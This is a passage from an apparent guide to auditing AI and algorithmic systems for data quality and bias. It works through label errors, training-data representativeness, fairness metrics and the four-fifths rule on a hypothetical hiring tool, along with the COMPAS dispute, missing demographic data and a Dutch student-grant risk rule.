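The last two results depend largely on the judgement of AI models. Physicians worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed MedCalc-Bench questions. Their answers matched the original in 10 cases and the recalculated one in 37, so the new answers are better but far from perfect. For CT-RATE, radiologists supported the new label in 72 of 97 disagreements. If those 97 are typical, about 2.7% of the original labels are wrong, not counting errors that both sets of labels share. This check compares the label only with the report, so it cannot detect a mistake the radiologist made in the report.

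Many of these errors have a common cause, so the labelling rules are worth requesting. In MedCalc-Bench, one faulty script counted part of a coma score twice. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) shows an X-ray that software labelled "pneumonia" because the word appeared in the report, even though the report read "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia."

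Wrong labels can change a model's score even when they barely affect how it ranks against other models. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on ImageNet. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports largely stable rankings after researchers relabelled four image collections, although the scores changed. Ye and colleagues found that the original MedCalc-Bench answers understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. Vendors may say that a few wrong labels make no difference, and they have some support when the aim is to choose between models, but an auditor usually reports a score, such as the share of good candidates the tool misses.

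Wrong labels also affect what a model learns. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model, one on the original answers and one on the recalculated answers. On the 50 questions that physicians had answered, the first copy was right 38.4% of the time and the second 51.9%. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because these 50 came from the most disputed cases.

Automated tools help find labels to repair, but they cannot replace the random sample. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and Kondermann, 2025) found that even the best tools for image collections missed up to 66% of label errors.

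### Comparing group shares

The training data should resemble the people the tool assesses, who in this case are the company's applicants and not the whole population of the country. The auditor can compare the age groups in the 8,000 training records with those among this year's 2,500 applicants:

| Age | Training records | Applicants this year | Training share ÷ applicant share |
|---|---|---|---|
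| Under 30 | 4,800 (60%) | 1,125 (45%) | 1.33 |
| 30 to 49 | 2,800 (35%) | 1,000 (40%) | 0.88 |
| 50 and over | 400 (5%) | 375 (15%) | 0.33 |

Older applicants are three times as common among the people the tool now assesses as in the data it learned from. The auditor also has to consider the numbers. If 5% of the vendor's 1,000 test records also belong to older applicants, and recruiters hired a fifth of them, any estimate of how many good older candidates the tool misses rests on ten people. (If the company doesn't record age, the auditor has to estimate it or find another source.)

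Old and new applications can contain the same mix of groups and still differ in other ways. The auditor can look for these differences by training a simple model to tell old applications from new ones. If the model does little better than guessing, the two sets are similar in the ways it can detect. If it nearly always succeeds, the auditor should find out why, although the reason may be as trivial as a new date format.

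Rafferty and Rajan trained a model to identify which of four large chest X-ray collections an image came from, and it did so almost perfectly. Most of the collections each came from a single hospital or health system. They also tested diagnostic models on images from hospitals the models weren't trained on. In one comparison, a model trained on Stanford Hospital images had a false positive rate of 21% on Stanford test images and 68% on images from a Boston hospital. The models also performed worse for age and sex groups with few images.

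### Why matching shares are not enough

Suppose that women account for half of a hiring model's training records and half of all applications. In those records, recruiters hired 1,000 of the 4,000 men (25%) and 600 of the 4,000 women (15%). Women's share of the records matches their share of applications, and every label may be accurate, but a model that learns to predict "hired" can still learn to prefer men. Adding more women's records from the same years would not fix this, because they would reflect the same pattern of hiring decisions.

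GAO warns that data can reflect historic inequities even when a group is well represented, and advises organisations to consult the people affected. The gap between 25% and 15% does not prove discrimination, since the men may have had more relevant experience. To find out, the auditor can randomly select 100 rejected men and 100 rejected women, remove names and other signs of sex, and have different recruiters reassess the applications using written criteria for the job. If they would interview 12 of the men and 30 of the women, the original recruiters probably held women to a higher standard. The new recruiters may share some of the original recruiters' preferences, so a small difference would not show that the labels are unbiased.

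### Choosing the variables

GAO expects organisations to document how they chose each variable and why they kept or dropped sensitive ones, such as sex. An expert at its forum also advised collecting as little sensitive data as possible. Collecting less can make it harder to check for bias, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. One solution is to keep group membership in a separate file that the auditor can use but the model cannot.

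Other fields can reveal a variable that the vendor has dropped, as career gaps can reveal sex. Suppose half the applicants are women and a simple model can guess an applicant's sex correctly 80% of the time from the remaining fields. The auditor should find out which fields make this possible and whether the job justifies using them. Availability for night shifts may differ between men and women but matters to a call centre that is open at night, whereas a career gap ten years ago is harder to justify. The auditor should also check that each field is available when the tool scores an applicant, to rule out leakage.

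In images and free text, nobody selects the variables one by one. Rafferty and Rajan describe how a model can learn to associate visible pacemakers or chest tubes with a disease without recognising the disease itself. A hiring model could similarly learn to favour the CV layout of a particular recruitment agency.

### Synthetic and imputed data

Imputed data are values filled in where the real ones were missing. Synthetic data are artificial records designed to resemble real ones, and developers often use them to protect privacy. Developers can also augment data by matching them with a larger database to fill gaps. Under GAO's procedures, the auditor obtains the original and altered data, the models used to produce the altered data, and the reasons for using them.

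Suppose 800 of the 10,000 old applications omit the applicant's years of experience, and the vendor fills in the average, six years. The auditor can test this method by hiding the answer in 200 records where it is known, applying the method and comparing the results with the real figures. If the method is off by an average of one year for applicants under 30 but 12 years for those over 50, it has made the older applicants look less experienced than they are. The auditor should also check whether the blanks come mainly from one office or group.

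A vendor might also create 800 synthetic applicants aged 50 or over to bring that group up to 1,200. This could help the model, but it adds no new facts about older people, because the vendor derived the new records from the 400 real ones. If recruiters treated those 400 unfairly, the synthetic records will probably repeat the pattern. The test data should contain only real applicants, and the auditor should count only real people when calculating margins of error.

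### Auditing very large collections

A random sample of 300 can reveal common errors but is almost useless for finding rare ones. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a 0.1% sample of CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that the full collection contains at least 136,000 images of people's résumés. That is about one image in 94,000, so a sample of 300 would almost certainly contain none.

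Small failure rates also produce many errors in a collection this large. CommonPool's curators used software to find and blur faces, which detected about 90% of them in the curators' own evaluation. Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million. The curators had disclosed in their datasheet that the collection very likely contained sensitive data. They intended it only for academic research, but the licence permits commercial use, and people had downloaded CommonPool and related datasets more than two million times.

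*Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025), which describes a searchable index of a large web collection, warns that even a million random pages can miss rare but serious clusters of harmful material. A search can find them, but only if the auditor knows what to look for. Running a classifier on every document avoids that problem, but the classifier can mislabel documents. In the *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* project, researchers checked 975 documents that a classifier had rated as severely harmful. They confirmed the rating for only 2.7% and judged 61% harmless, including source code and chemical safety sheets. They sampled only documents that the classifier had rated as harmful, so the check does not show how much harmful text the classifier missed.

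### When the vendor will not disclose the data

Many companies do not say what data they used to train their models. An auditor who cannot get a copy of the data can ask to inspect a random sample on the vendor's premises, or to watch the vendor's staff run the tests. The vendor may also agree to supply its labelling rules and the number of records in each group. These are weaker evidence than the records themselves, because the vendor controls what the auditor sees.

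*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes cryptographic methods that could reduce this dependence. Some are meant to certify statistical properties of the training data, such as the share of records from each group, without revealing any individual record. Others are meant to show that particular records were in the data. Neither kind would show whether a recruiter's decision was fair or a label was right.

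A finished model sometimes contains clues about its training data. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and developers usually build the list of tokens from strings that occur often in a large body of text. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) recounts how researchers found that many of the longest Chinese tokens in OpenAI's GPT-4o were phrases associated with spam, pornography, gambling or scams. This suggests that the text used to build the list contained a lot of such material, but it doesn't show how much of it OpenAI used to train the model. If a vendor names a public dataset as one of its sources, the auditor can also examine that dataset directly.

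Under GAO's guide, auditors can judge data to be sufficiently reliable, not sufficiently reliable or of "undetermined reliability". They use the third category when they cannot get enough information, for example because a private company limits access or someone has deleted the original files. GAO expects auditors to look for other evidence first, such as research by people who have used the same data, and does not accept poor planning as an excuse. For the hiring tool, the report should list the records the auditor requested and the vendor's response to each request, and state that the reliability of the training data is undetermined. The auditor can still test the tool on the company's own applicants, but good results would not change the judgment about the training data.

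## Measuring bias in outcomes

An auditor can measure bias in a system's results without seeing its training data. The auditor needs each person's group and the system's decision, and for some measures also the outcome that the system predicts. The hiring tool's 1,000 test applicants, for example, were 500 men and 500 women. Suppose the auditor splits the confusion matrix by sex:

| | Men | Women |
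|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted, recruiters hired | 90 | 60 |
| Shortlisted, recruiters turned down | 60 | 40 |
| Not shortlisted, recruiters hired | 35 | 15 |
| Not shortlisted, recruiters turned down | 315 | 385 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

Four rates follow for each sex:

| Measure | Formula | Men | Women | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Shortlisted ÷ all applicants | 30% | 20% | How often does each group get through? |
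| False negative rate | Hired but not shortlisted ÷ all hired | 28% | 20% | How many wanted applicants does the tool miss? |
| False positive rate | Turned down but shortlisted ÷ all turned down | 16% | 9% | How many unwanted applicants get through? |
| Precision | Hired and shortlisted ÷ all shortlisted | 60% | 60% | How far can a recruiter rely on the shortlist? |

The impact ratio for women, their selection rate divided by the men's, is 0.67.

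Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines four kinds of equality between groups. Statistical parity means equal selection rates. Error rate balance means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Predictive parity means equal precision. Calibration is similar to predictive parity, but it applies at every score and not just above the threshold. If Y = 1 means that the outcome occurred and S is the score, a tool is calibrated when, for every score s,

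P(Y = 1 | S = s, men) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, women)

In a calibrated hiring tool, the recruiters would have hired the same share of men who score 70 as of women who score 70.

The tool looks different on each of these three measures. It shortlists women at two-thirds of the rate for men, its shortlist is equally precise for both, and it misses a smaller share of the women the recruiters hired than of the men. A vendor could truthfully quote whichever result it preferred. Only the selection rate does not depend on the recruiters' past decisions. If they turned down good women, the 20% miss rate for women is too low.

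All of these measures compare groups. Cen and Alur also describe individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar results. In their formula, D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L × d(x, x′), the difference between two people's results may be at most L times the difference between the people. It is hard to decide what makes two applicants similar, such as whether a career gap counts.

### The four-fifths rule

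The EEOC (2024) sets out the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Several federal agencies adopted the guidelines on August 25, 1978, according to the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*. The hiring tool shortlists 30% of men, so the minimum rate for women under the rule is four-fifths of that, or 24%. That would be 120 of the 500 women, but the tool shortlisted only 100.

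A gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting programme brought in an unusual mix of applicants. If an employer kept no records, the agencies may infer adverse impact if a group is under-represented in its workforce.

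The National Law Review reports that the EEOC projected November 2026 for a final rule withdrawing its version of the guidelines, but the withdrawal would not change other agencies' use of them. An auditor can use the ratio either way, as long as the report doesn't present 0.8 as a boundary between fair and unfair. Audits under New York City's Local Law 144 also report impact ratios, but a bad ratio triggers no action, as *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out.

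### Size and chance

The impact ratio measures how large a gap is. A significance test asks how often chance would produce a gap at least that large if group membership made no difference. The standard test for two selection rates calculates

z = (a − b) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where a and b are the two rates, p is the rate for both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The formula is unreliable for small groups, for which auditors can use Fisher's exact test, a calculation that counts every possible way of distributing the selections. The two employers below need different conclusions:

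| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) |
| Women selected | 7 of 20 (35%) | 4,700 of 10,000 (47%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| z | 0.96 | 4.24 |
| Probability of a gap this large by chance | About 52% (exact test) | About 0.002% |
| 95% interval for the gap, in percentage points | −15 to 45 | 1.6 to 4.4 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but a gap this large would appear about half the time even if sex played no part in selection. If it had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80. However, the interval also includes a gap of 45 points, so the data can't establish bias or rule it out.

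The large employer passes the rule, but its gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Something in the process or in the applicants' qualifications differs between men and women. Whether a gap of three percentage points matters is a judgement that statistics can't settle. Here, 300 more women would have been selected at the men's rate, which is hard to dismiss as trivial.

For the hiring tool, z is 3.65, and the probability is about 1 in 4,000. The gap is large and unlikely to be due to chance.

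### How a threshold can hide bias

Many tools produce a score, and the selection rate depends on where the employer sets the cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median for the whole group. With the cut-off at the median, the impact ratio is 1. But the employer interviews only people who score 85 or more, which 15 men and 5 women do. At that cut-off the ratio is 0.33, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

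*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) examines New York's rules for scored tools, which compare how many people in each group score above the median. This comparison can hide differences between groups, and an earlier draft of the rules compared average scores, which can hide even more. In one of the paper's invented examples, both groups average 50, but one group's scores cluster around 50 while the other's are more spread out. Both the mean and the median comparison give a perfect ratio of 1, but a high cut-off favours the spread-out group and a low one favours the other.

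They then looked at a recruitment company's scores for 77,460 candidates. The company had trained ten models and used a cut-off of 50 out of 100. Each model was checked for bias by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 checks. In four of them, the result under the four-fifths rule differed between the median and the real cut-off for at least one group. In three of those four, a ratio was below 0.8 at the cut-off but not at the median. With one model, for example, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cut-off. In the fourth, Asian candidates were wrongly flagged as disadvantaged when the median was used, with a ratio of 0.799 compared with 0.91 at the cut-off.

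When the future cut-off is unknown, Filippi and colleagues suggest calculating the ratio at every possible cut-off. An auditor can then report the average ratio, or the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For Black candidates scored by the same model, that share was 33%. If the employer has already chosen a cut-off, Filippi and colleagues prefer to test that one. An auditor of the hiring tool should therefore test at 60, and also at 75 if the company is thinking of raising the cut-off.

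### Why the measures conflict

The base rate usually prevents a tool from satisfying every measure at once. It is the share of each group that has the outcome, such as the share of applicants the recruiters hired. Chouldechova shows the conflict with a formula relating the base rate (p), precision (PPV, for positive predictive value), the false negative rate (FNR) and the false positive rate (FPR).

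The formula takes three steps to derive. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, so there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false flags for every correct one. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in two groups, whose base rates are 0.5 and 0.3:

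| For every 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| Do not have the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.47 | 0.20 |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people without the outcome are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The vendor could equalize the error rates by lowering group A's false positive rate to 0.20 while keeping its false negative rate at 0.3. Then 350 of the 450 flags in group A would be correct, so precision would be 78% there but still 60% in group B.

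Calibration leads to the same conflict. For a score with only two values, calibration implies predictive parity, so the formula applies directly. For scores with more values, Chouldechova cites Kleinberg and colleagues, who showed that a calibrated score cannot also have equal averages across groups both among people with the outcome and among people without it. Equal base rates or perfect predictions would remove the conflict, but auditors rarely see either.

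### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became a public argument in 2016, when ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS, software developed by Northpointe that gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its journalists obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them with criminal records. They counted a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend within two years.

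| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the software was biased. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a medium or high score, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to receive a low score. Chouldechova considers a simple hypothetical policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty would differ between groups by the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the extra time were ten months, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about two months longer on average than white ones.

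Northpointe rejected the charge, arguing that a score should mean the same thing for every defendant. It showed that Black and white defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates, and other researchers found the scores well calibrated by race. Northpointe's argument is serious because a judge sees the score and cannot know who will reoffend. If a 7 stood for different risks in the two groups, the judge would have to take race into account to read it correctly.

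Critics also said that ProPublica had set the cut-off too low by counting medium scores. But ProPublica found a gap even when it counted only scores of 8 to 10, with Black defendants about three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

The base rates account for much of the disagreement. If precision were 61% and the false negative rate 37% in both groups, close to the figures for all defendants, the formula would still give false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. Northpointe could not have equalised the error rates while keeping precision equal without a much better way to predict.

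But the base rates themselves are open to question. *How to (partially) evaluate automated decision systems* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2018) cites a re-analysis that pointed out that COMPAS predicts arrests, not crimes. It also describes a study of drug policing in Oakland, California, where arrests were concentrated in largely non-white, low-income areas although estimated drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing. Neither side's measure would detect that, because both rely on the same arrest records.

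Both sides' calculations are sound, but they disagree about whether equal treatment means that groups have equal error rates or that a score means the same thing for each group. An auditor of a tool like this should report both measures. By Northpointe's standard, the second of these, the tool also had a problem that attracted less attention. Of the people rated high risk, 61% of men but only 48% of women reoffended within two years, so the same label overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

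### Combined groups, small groups and many tests

A tool can pass for sex and for ethnicity separately and still fail for a combination of the two. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of four groups:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Black | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Both ethnicities | 90 of 200 (45%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 170 of 400 |

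The impact ratio is 0.89 for both women and Black applicants, and both pass. For Black women it is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.60.

Auditors can only find such gaps if they look for them. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik describe a method that searches the data for subgroups with unusually poor predictions. When its developers applied it to COMPAS, they found that the software significantly overestimated the risk of women charged with misdemeanours in half of its risk groups. Most of the debate had also left out Hispanic defendants until *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) compared their results with those of other defendants and reported evidence of disparate impact.

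Dividing people into more groups leaves fewer people in each. jfa's *Algorithm auditing*, a guide to a free software package, uses COMPAS data to compare precision across ethnic groups. For 31 Asian defendants, the estimate is 50%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 93%. The interval is wide because only four of the 31 had a positive prediction. Reporting the 50% without the interval would hide how uncertain the estimate is.

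When numbers are small, the guidelines suggest using evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 50% and 35%, an auditor needs about 170 people in each group. A company that receives 20 applications a month from each group could reach that in nine months if the tool and the threshold stay the same.

Small groups can also distort other groups' ratios, because the group with the highest selection rate becomes the standard for the rest. If one group has only two applicants and the employer selects both, that group's rate is 100%, and any group with a rate below 80% appears to fail. The auditor should set a minimum size for the comparison group and list smaller groups separately in the same report.

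Testing many groups produces false alarms. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons where no real difference exists, and treats anything below a 5% probability as significant, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the limit becomes 0.25%, and the hiring tool's gap between men and women would still be significant.

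This correction makes real gaps harder to detect, especially in small groups. The jfa package starts with one test across all groups before comparing pairs. In its example, the overall test is significant, but only African American and white defendants differ significantly from each other. Another approach is to name a few main comparisons in advance, apply the correction to those, and treat any other gap as a lead to check on new data.

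### Choosing a measure before seeing results

The choice of measure can decide the verdict, and Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik warn that a developer can use it strategically to hide bias. The auditor should therefore choose the measure, and write down the reason, before anyone calculates a result. The choice depends mainly on what a mistake does to the person and how far the auditor trusts the recorded outcomes:

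- If the recorded outcomes may be biased, compare selection rates, which do not use them.
- If a wrong flag hurts someone, as in a fraud investigation, compare false positive rates.
- If a missed case hurts someone, as when a tool overlooks a good applicant, compare false negative rates.
- If people act on the score as an estimate of risk, check calibration.

The same type of error can harm people in one system and benefit them in another. A false positive from COMPAS may lead to a defendant losing their freedom, while one from the hiring tool gives an applicant an interview. Chouldechova considers statistical parity well suited to employment but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. The jfa package includes a questionnaire that helps auditors without statistical training choose a measure. It is a useful starting point for discussion, but people still have to decide whose harm matters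 more.

For the hiring tool, the impact ratio should be the first measure, because the recruiters' labels may be biased. The written plan might state that the auditor will compare men and women who applied between January and June, using the threshold of 60. A ratio below 0.8 with a probability below 5% will count as a disparity that the company has to explain. If the ratio is below 0.8 but the gap is not statistically significant, the result will count as inconclusive and the auditor will collect more data. If the gap is significant but the ratio is above 0.8, the plan will require a judgement about whether the gap matters in practice. The second measure will be the false negative rate, based on a new review of the applications by recruiters who cannot see the applicant's sex.

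### From a disparity to a finding

A disparity is a difference in results. Before calling it discrimination, an auditor has to find out what causes it, whether the job's requirements justify it, and whether another method would work as well with a smaller disparity.

To find the cause of a gap, an auditor first identifies the stage at which it appears. Suppose the recruiters hire 60 of the 150 men on the shortlist and 40 of the 100 women. They hire 40% of each, so the whole gap comes from the tool. Under the federal guidelines, the agencies usually do not examine the separate stages if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. An auditor should examine them anyway, because a preference for women at interview could mask the tool's bias towards men, and the women the tool rejected would still have lost their chance of being hired.

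The auditor next needs to find what drives the scores. Comparing results for people with similar qualifications helps, but an experiment gives stronger evidence because the auditor changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Cen and Alur cite a study in which researchers answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with African-American-sounding names. For the hiring tool, scoring the same applications with and without career gaps would show whether the gaps are part of the cause.

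The company may reply that the job justifies the difference. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question under civil rights law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. The guidelines treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, meaning that the employer has evidence connecting it to job performance. Under them, evidence good enough to support a pass mark may not be good enough to support ranking applicants. The company can't justify the difference by saying that the model found a pattern in its data, because the pattern may come from the recruiters' preferences.

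Even a justified procedure may have a less discriminatory alternative. Where two procedures are substantially equally valid, the guidelines tell the employer to use the one with less adverse impact. To look for one, the auditor can ask the vendor to run several versions on the same 1,000 applicants. Suppose new recruiters, who cannot see the applicants' sex or career gaps, judge 240 of the 1,000 to be suitable:

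| Version | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio | Suitable people on the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tool, threshold 60 | 150 | 100 | 0.67 | 160 of 250 (64%) |
| Retrained without career gaps | 135 | 115 | 0.85 | 158 of 250 (63%) |
| Current tool, threshold 50 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 196 of 360 (54%) |
| Lottery | 125 | 125 | 1.00 | 60 of 250 (24%) |

The retrained version is the best candidate. It finds two fewer suitable people, a difference that could easily be chance. The lottery has a perfect ratio but is useless for choosing staff. Lowering the threshold finds 36 more suitable people than the current tool but requires 110 more interviews, and the two sides could reasonably disagree about whether that serves the employer equally well. The National Law Review reports that, under the Justice Department's 2026 opinion, cost and ease of administration would count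 among the employer's needs. US employers cannot lower the threshold for women alone, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cut-off scores by sex or race.

The auditor can now write the finding in four parts. The criterion is the four-fifths rule, which the company adopted in its contract with the vendor. The condition is an impact ratio of 0.67 for women, a gap that chance would produce about once in 4,000 times. The cause is the model's use of career gaps, which the vendor has no evidence are related to job performance. The effect is that the tool shortlisted 50 fewer women than it would have if it had shortlisted them at the same rate as men. The recommendation is to adopt the retrained version once the auditor has confirmed its results on applicants whose data was not used to choose it.

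## Measuring bias when group data are missing

Many organisations never ask applicants about their sex or ethnicity, and when others ask, some applicants leave the question blank. An auditor can still learn something about bias, but with less precision.

### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a company can record both under the ordinary rules. To record ethnicity, it needs explicit consent or another specific exception, and a job applicant who wants to please an employer may not be free to refuse consent.

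Since July 2026, the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* has provided a wider exception for detecting and correcting bias. The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that harmful bias can also come from deployers, or from systems outside the high-risk category. Both the hiring tool's vendor and the call-centre company could therefore use the exception, if they meet these conditions:

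- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with strong security, such as replacing names with codes.
- It strictly controls access and documents it.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
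- It records why it needed the data.

Read literally, the fourth condition prevents the company from sending an outside auditor a file that lists applicants' ethnicity. The auditor could instead write the analysis code, have the company's staff run it, and receive only the totals. But then the auditor has to check that the staff ran the right code on the right file.

Article 4a does not oblige deployers to test for bias, and the GDPR still applies. The exception may also not cover simple scoring rules that officials wrote by hand, because an "AI system" under the Act has to infer from its input how to produce its output (Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

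### Four remedies

| Remedy | Accuracy | Privacy | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask people | Usually best, for those who answer | People can refuse, but the organisation holds sensitive data | Those who refuse may differ from those who answer |
| Link to official statistics | High for recorded facts, such as country of birth | The auditor sees only group totals | The statistics office may refuse, or its categories may not fit |
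| Infer group from name and address | Varies by group and country | Creates a guess about people who never agreed to it | Wrong guesses can hide a gap or exaggerate it |
| Search for affected clusters | Does not identify the protected group | Needs no sensitive data | May miss the group, or find a cluster with no link to it |

Asking is the best place to start. The employer should explain the purpose and store the answers separately from the applications.

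Inferring ethnicity usually means combining two probabilities, one based on a person's surname and the other on where they live. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to a minority, and the applicant's district is home to 3% of that minority but 1% of everyone else. The odds that the applicant belongs to the minority are 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or two to one, a probability of 67%. The method works badly for people who changed their surname at marriage and for groups whose names are common in the rest of the population.

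Even random mistakes in assigning people to groups can change an audit's result. If a tool shortlists 50% of the majority and 35% of an equally large minority, its impact ratio is 0.70. If the auditor misclassifies a fifth of each group, the measured rates become 47% and 38%. The ratio rises to 0.81, and the tool appears to pass the four-fifths rule. Mistakes that are related to the tool's score can distort the ratio in either direction, a particular danger when the tool itself uses the address.

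### Bounds on the impact ratio

If some people don't state their group, the auditor can calculate how much their answers could change the result. Suppose 250 of 500 men and 180 of 400 women advanced to an interview. The rates are 50% and 45%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and 48 of them advanced.

The worst case for women is that all 48 who advanced are men and all 52 who did not are women. Any other division would give the women a success or the men a failure, and either change would raise the ratio. The worst case gives

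- men: (250 + 48) ÷ (500 + 48) = 54.4%
- women: 180 ÷ (400 + 52) = 39.8%
- ratio: 39.8 ÷ 54.4 = 0.73

In general, if *u* people are unknown and *v* of them advanced, the lowest possible ratio is

[women advanced ÷ (women + u − v)] ÷ [(men advanced + v) ÷ (men + v)]

The opposite division would make the women's rate 1.12 times the men's. The auditor should report the 0.90 with this range, and cannot conclude that the tool meets the four-fifths rule. The range accounts only for the missing answers, so chance variation adds further uncertainty.

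Suppose the company contacts the 100 people of unknown sex again, and 25 men and 25 women reply. If 12 from each group had advanced, the worst case rises to 0.82, and the tool passes whatever the sex of the other 50.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), used a simpler bound on audits published under New York City's hiring law, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The law requires audits to state how many people are unknown, but the calculation also has to work without knowing how many of them advanced. For each group, Gerchick and colleagues therefore assumed that all *x* unknown people belonged to it, and that either none or all of them advanced:

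advanced ÷ (group + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (advanced + x) ÷ (group + x)

They left the other groups' rates unchanged. In the example, the women's rate could be as low as 180 ÷ 500, or 36%, which gives a ratio of 0.72. This is close to the exact 0.73, but the two methods can differ more when few people advance, and the simpler bound is not always the more cautious one. Suppose only 50 of the 500 men, 36 of the 400 women and 10 of the 100 unknowns had advanced. The simpler bound would still be 0.72, but the exact one would be 0.62, because the unknowns who advanced could all be men and raise the men's rate.

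By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same group proportions as the known ones. In the example, about 44 of the 100 unknown applicants would then be women, and the lowest ratio would be 0.81 if the men's rate stayed the same.

Both percentages show how many ratios might be below 0.8 once the missing people are counted. They don't estimate how many tools are biased. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the people whose group is unknown are unlikely to all belong to a single group, but the research they reviewed suggests that the milder assumption is also unlikely to hold. For very small groups, such as Native Hawaiians, a few missing answers can make almost any ratio possible.

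### The Dutch student-grant rule

Official statistics and clustering both played a part in an audit of DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant, and DUO wanted to find those who only claimed to have moved out. From 2012 to 2023, it gave more than 350,000 students a risk score based on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' address. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, give the formula:

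score = education factor × (points for age and distance + correction)

The education factor ranged from 1.2 for the lowest vocational courses to 0.8 for university. Younger students and those living closer to their parents received more points. The correction depended on mismatches in the student's age records and on how long the student had lived away. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. For example, a 21-year-old living three kilometres from their parents received 65 points for age and distance. With no correction, this student scored 78 on the lowest vocational course, which was high risk, but 52 at university.

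The rule used no machine learning and apparently had little evidence behind it. The Dutch data protection authority found that its factors rested on "experience and common sense" without objective justification, according to DataGuidance. A DUO employee went through each region's list in order of score and chose by hand whom to investigate. DUO checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022.

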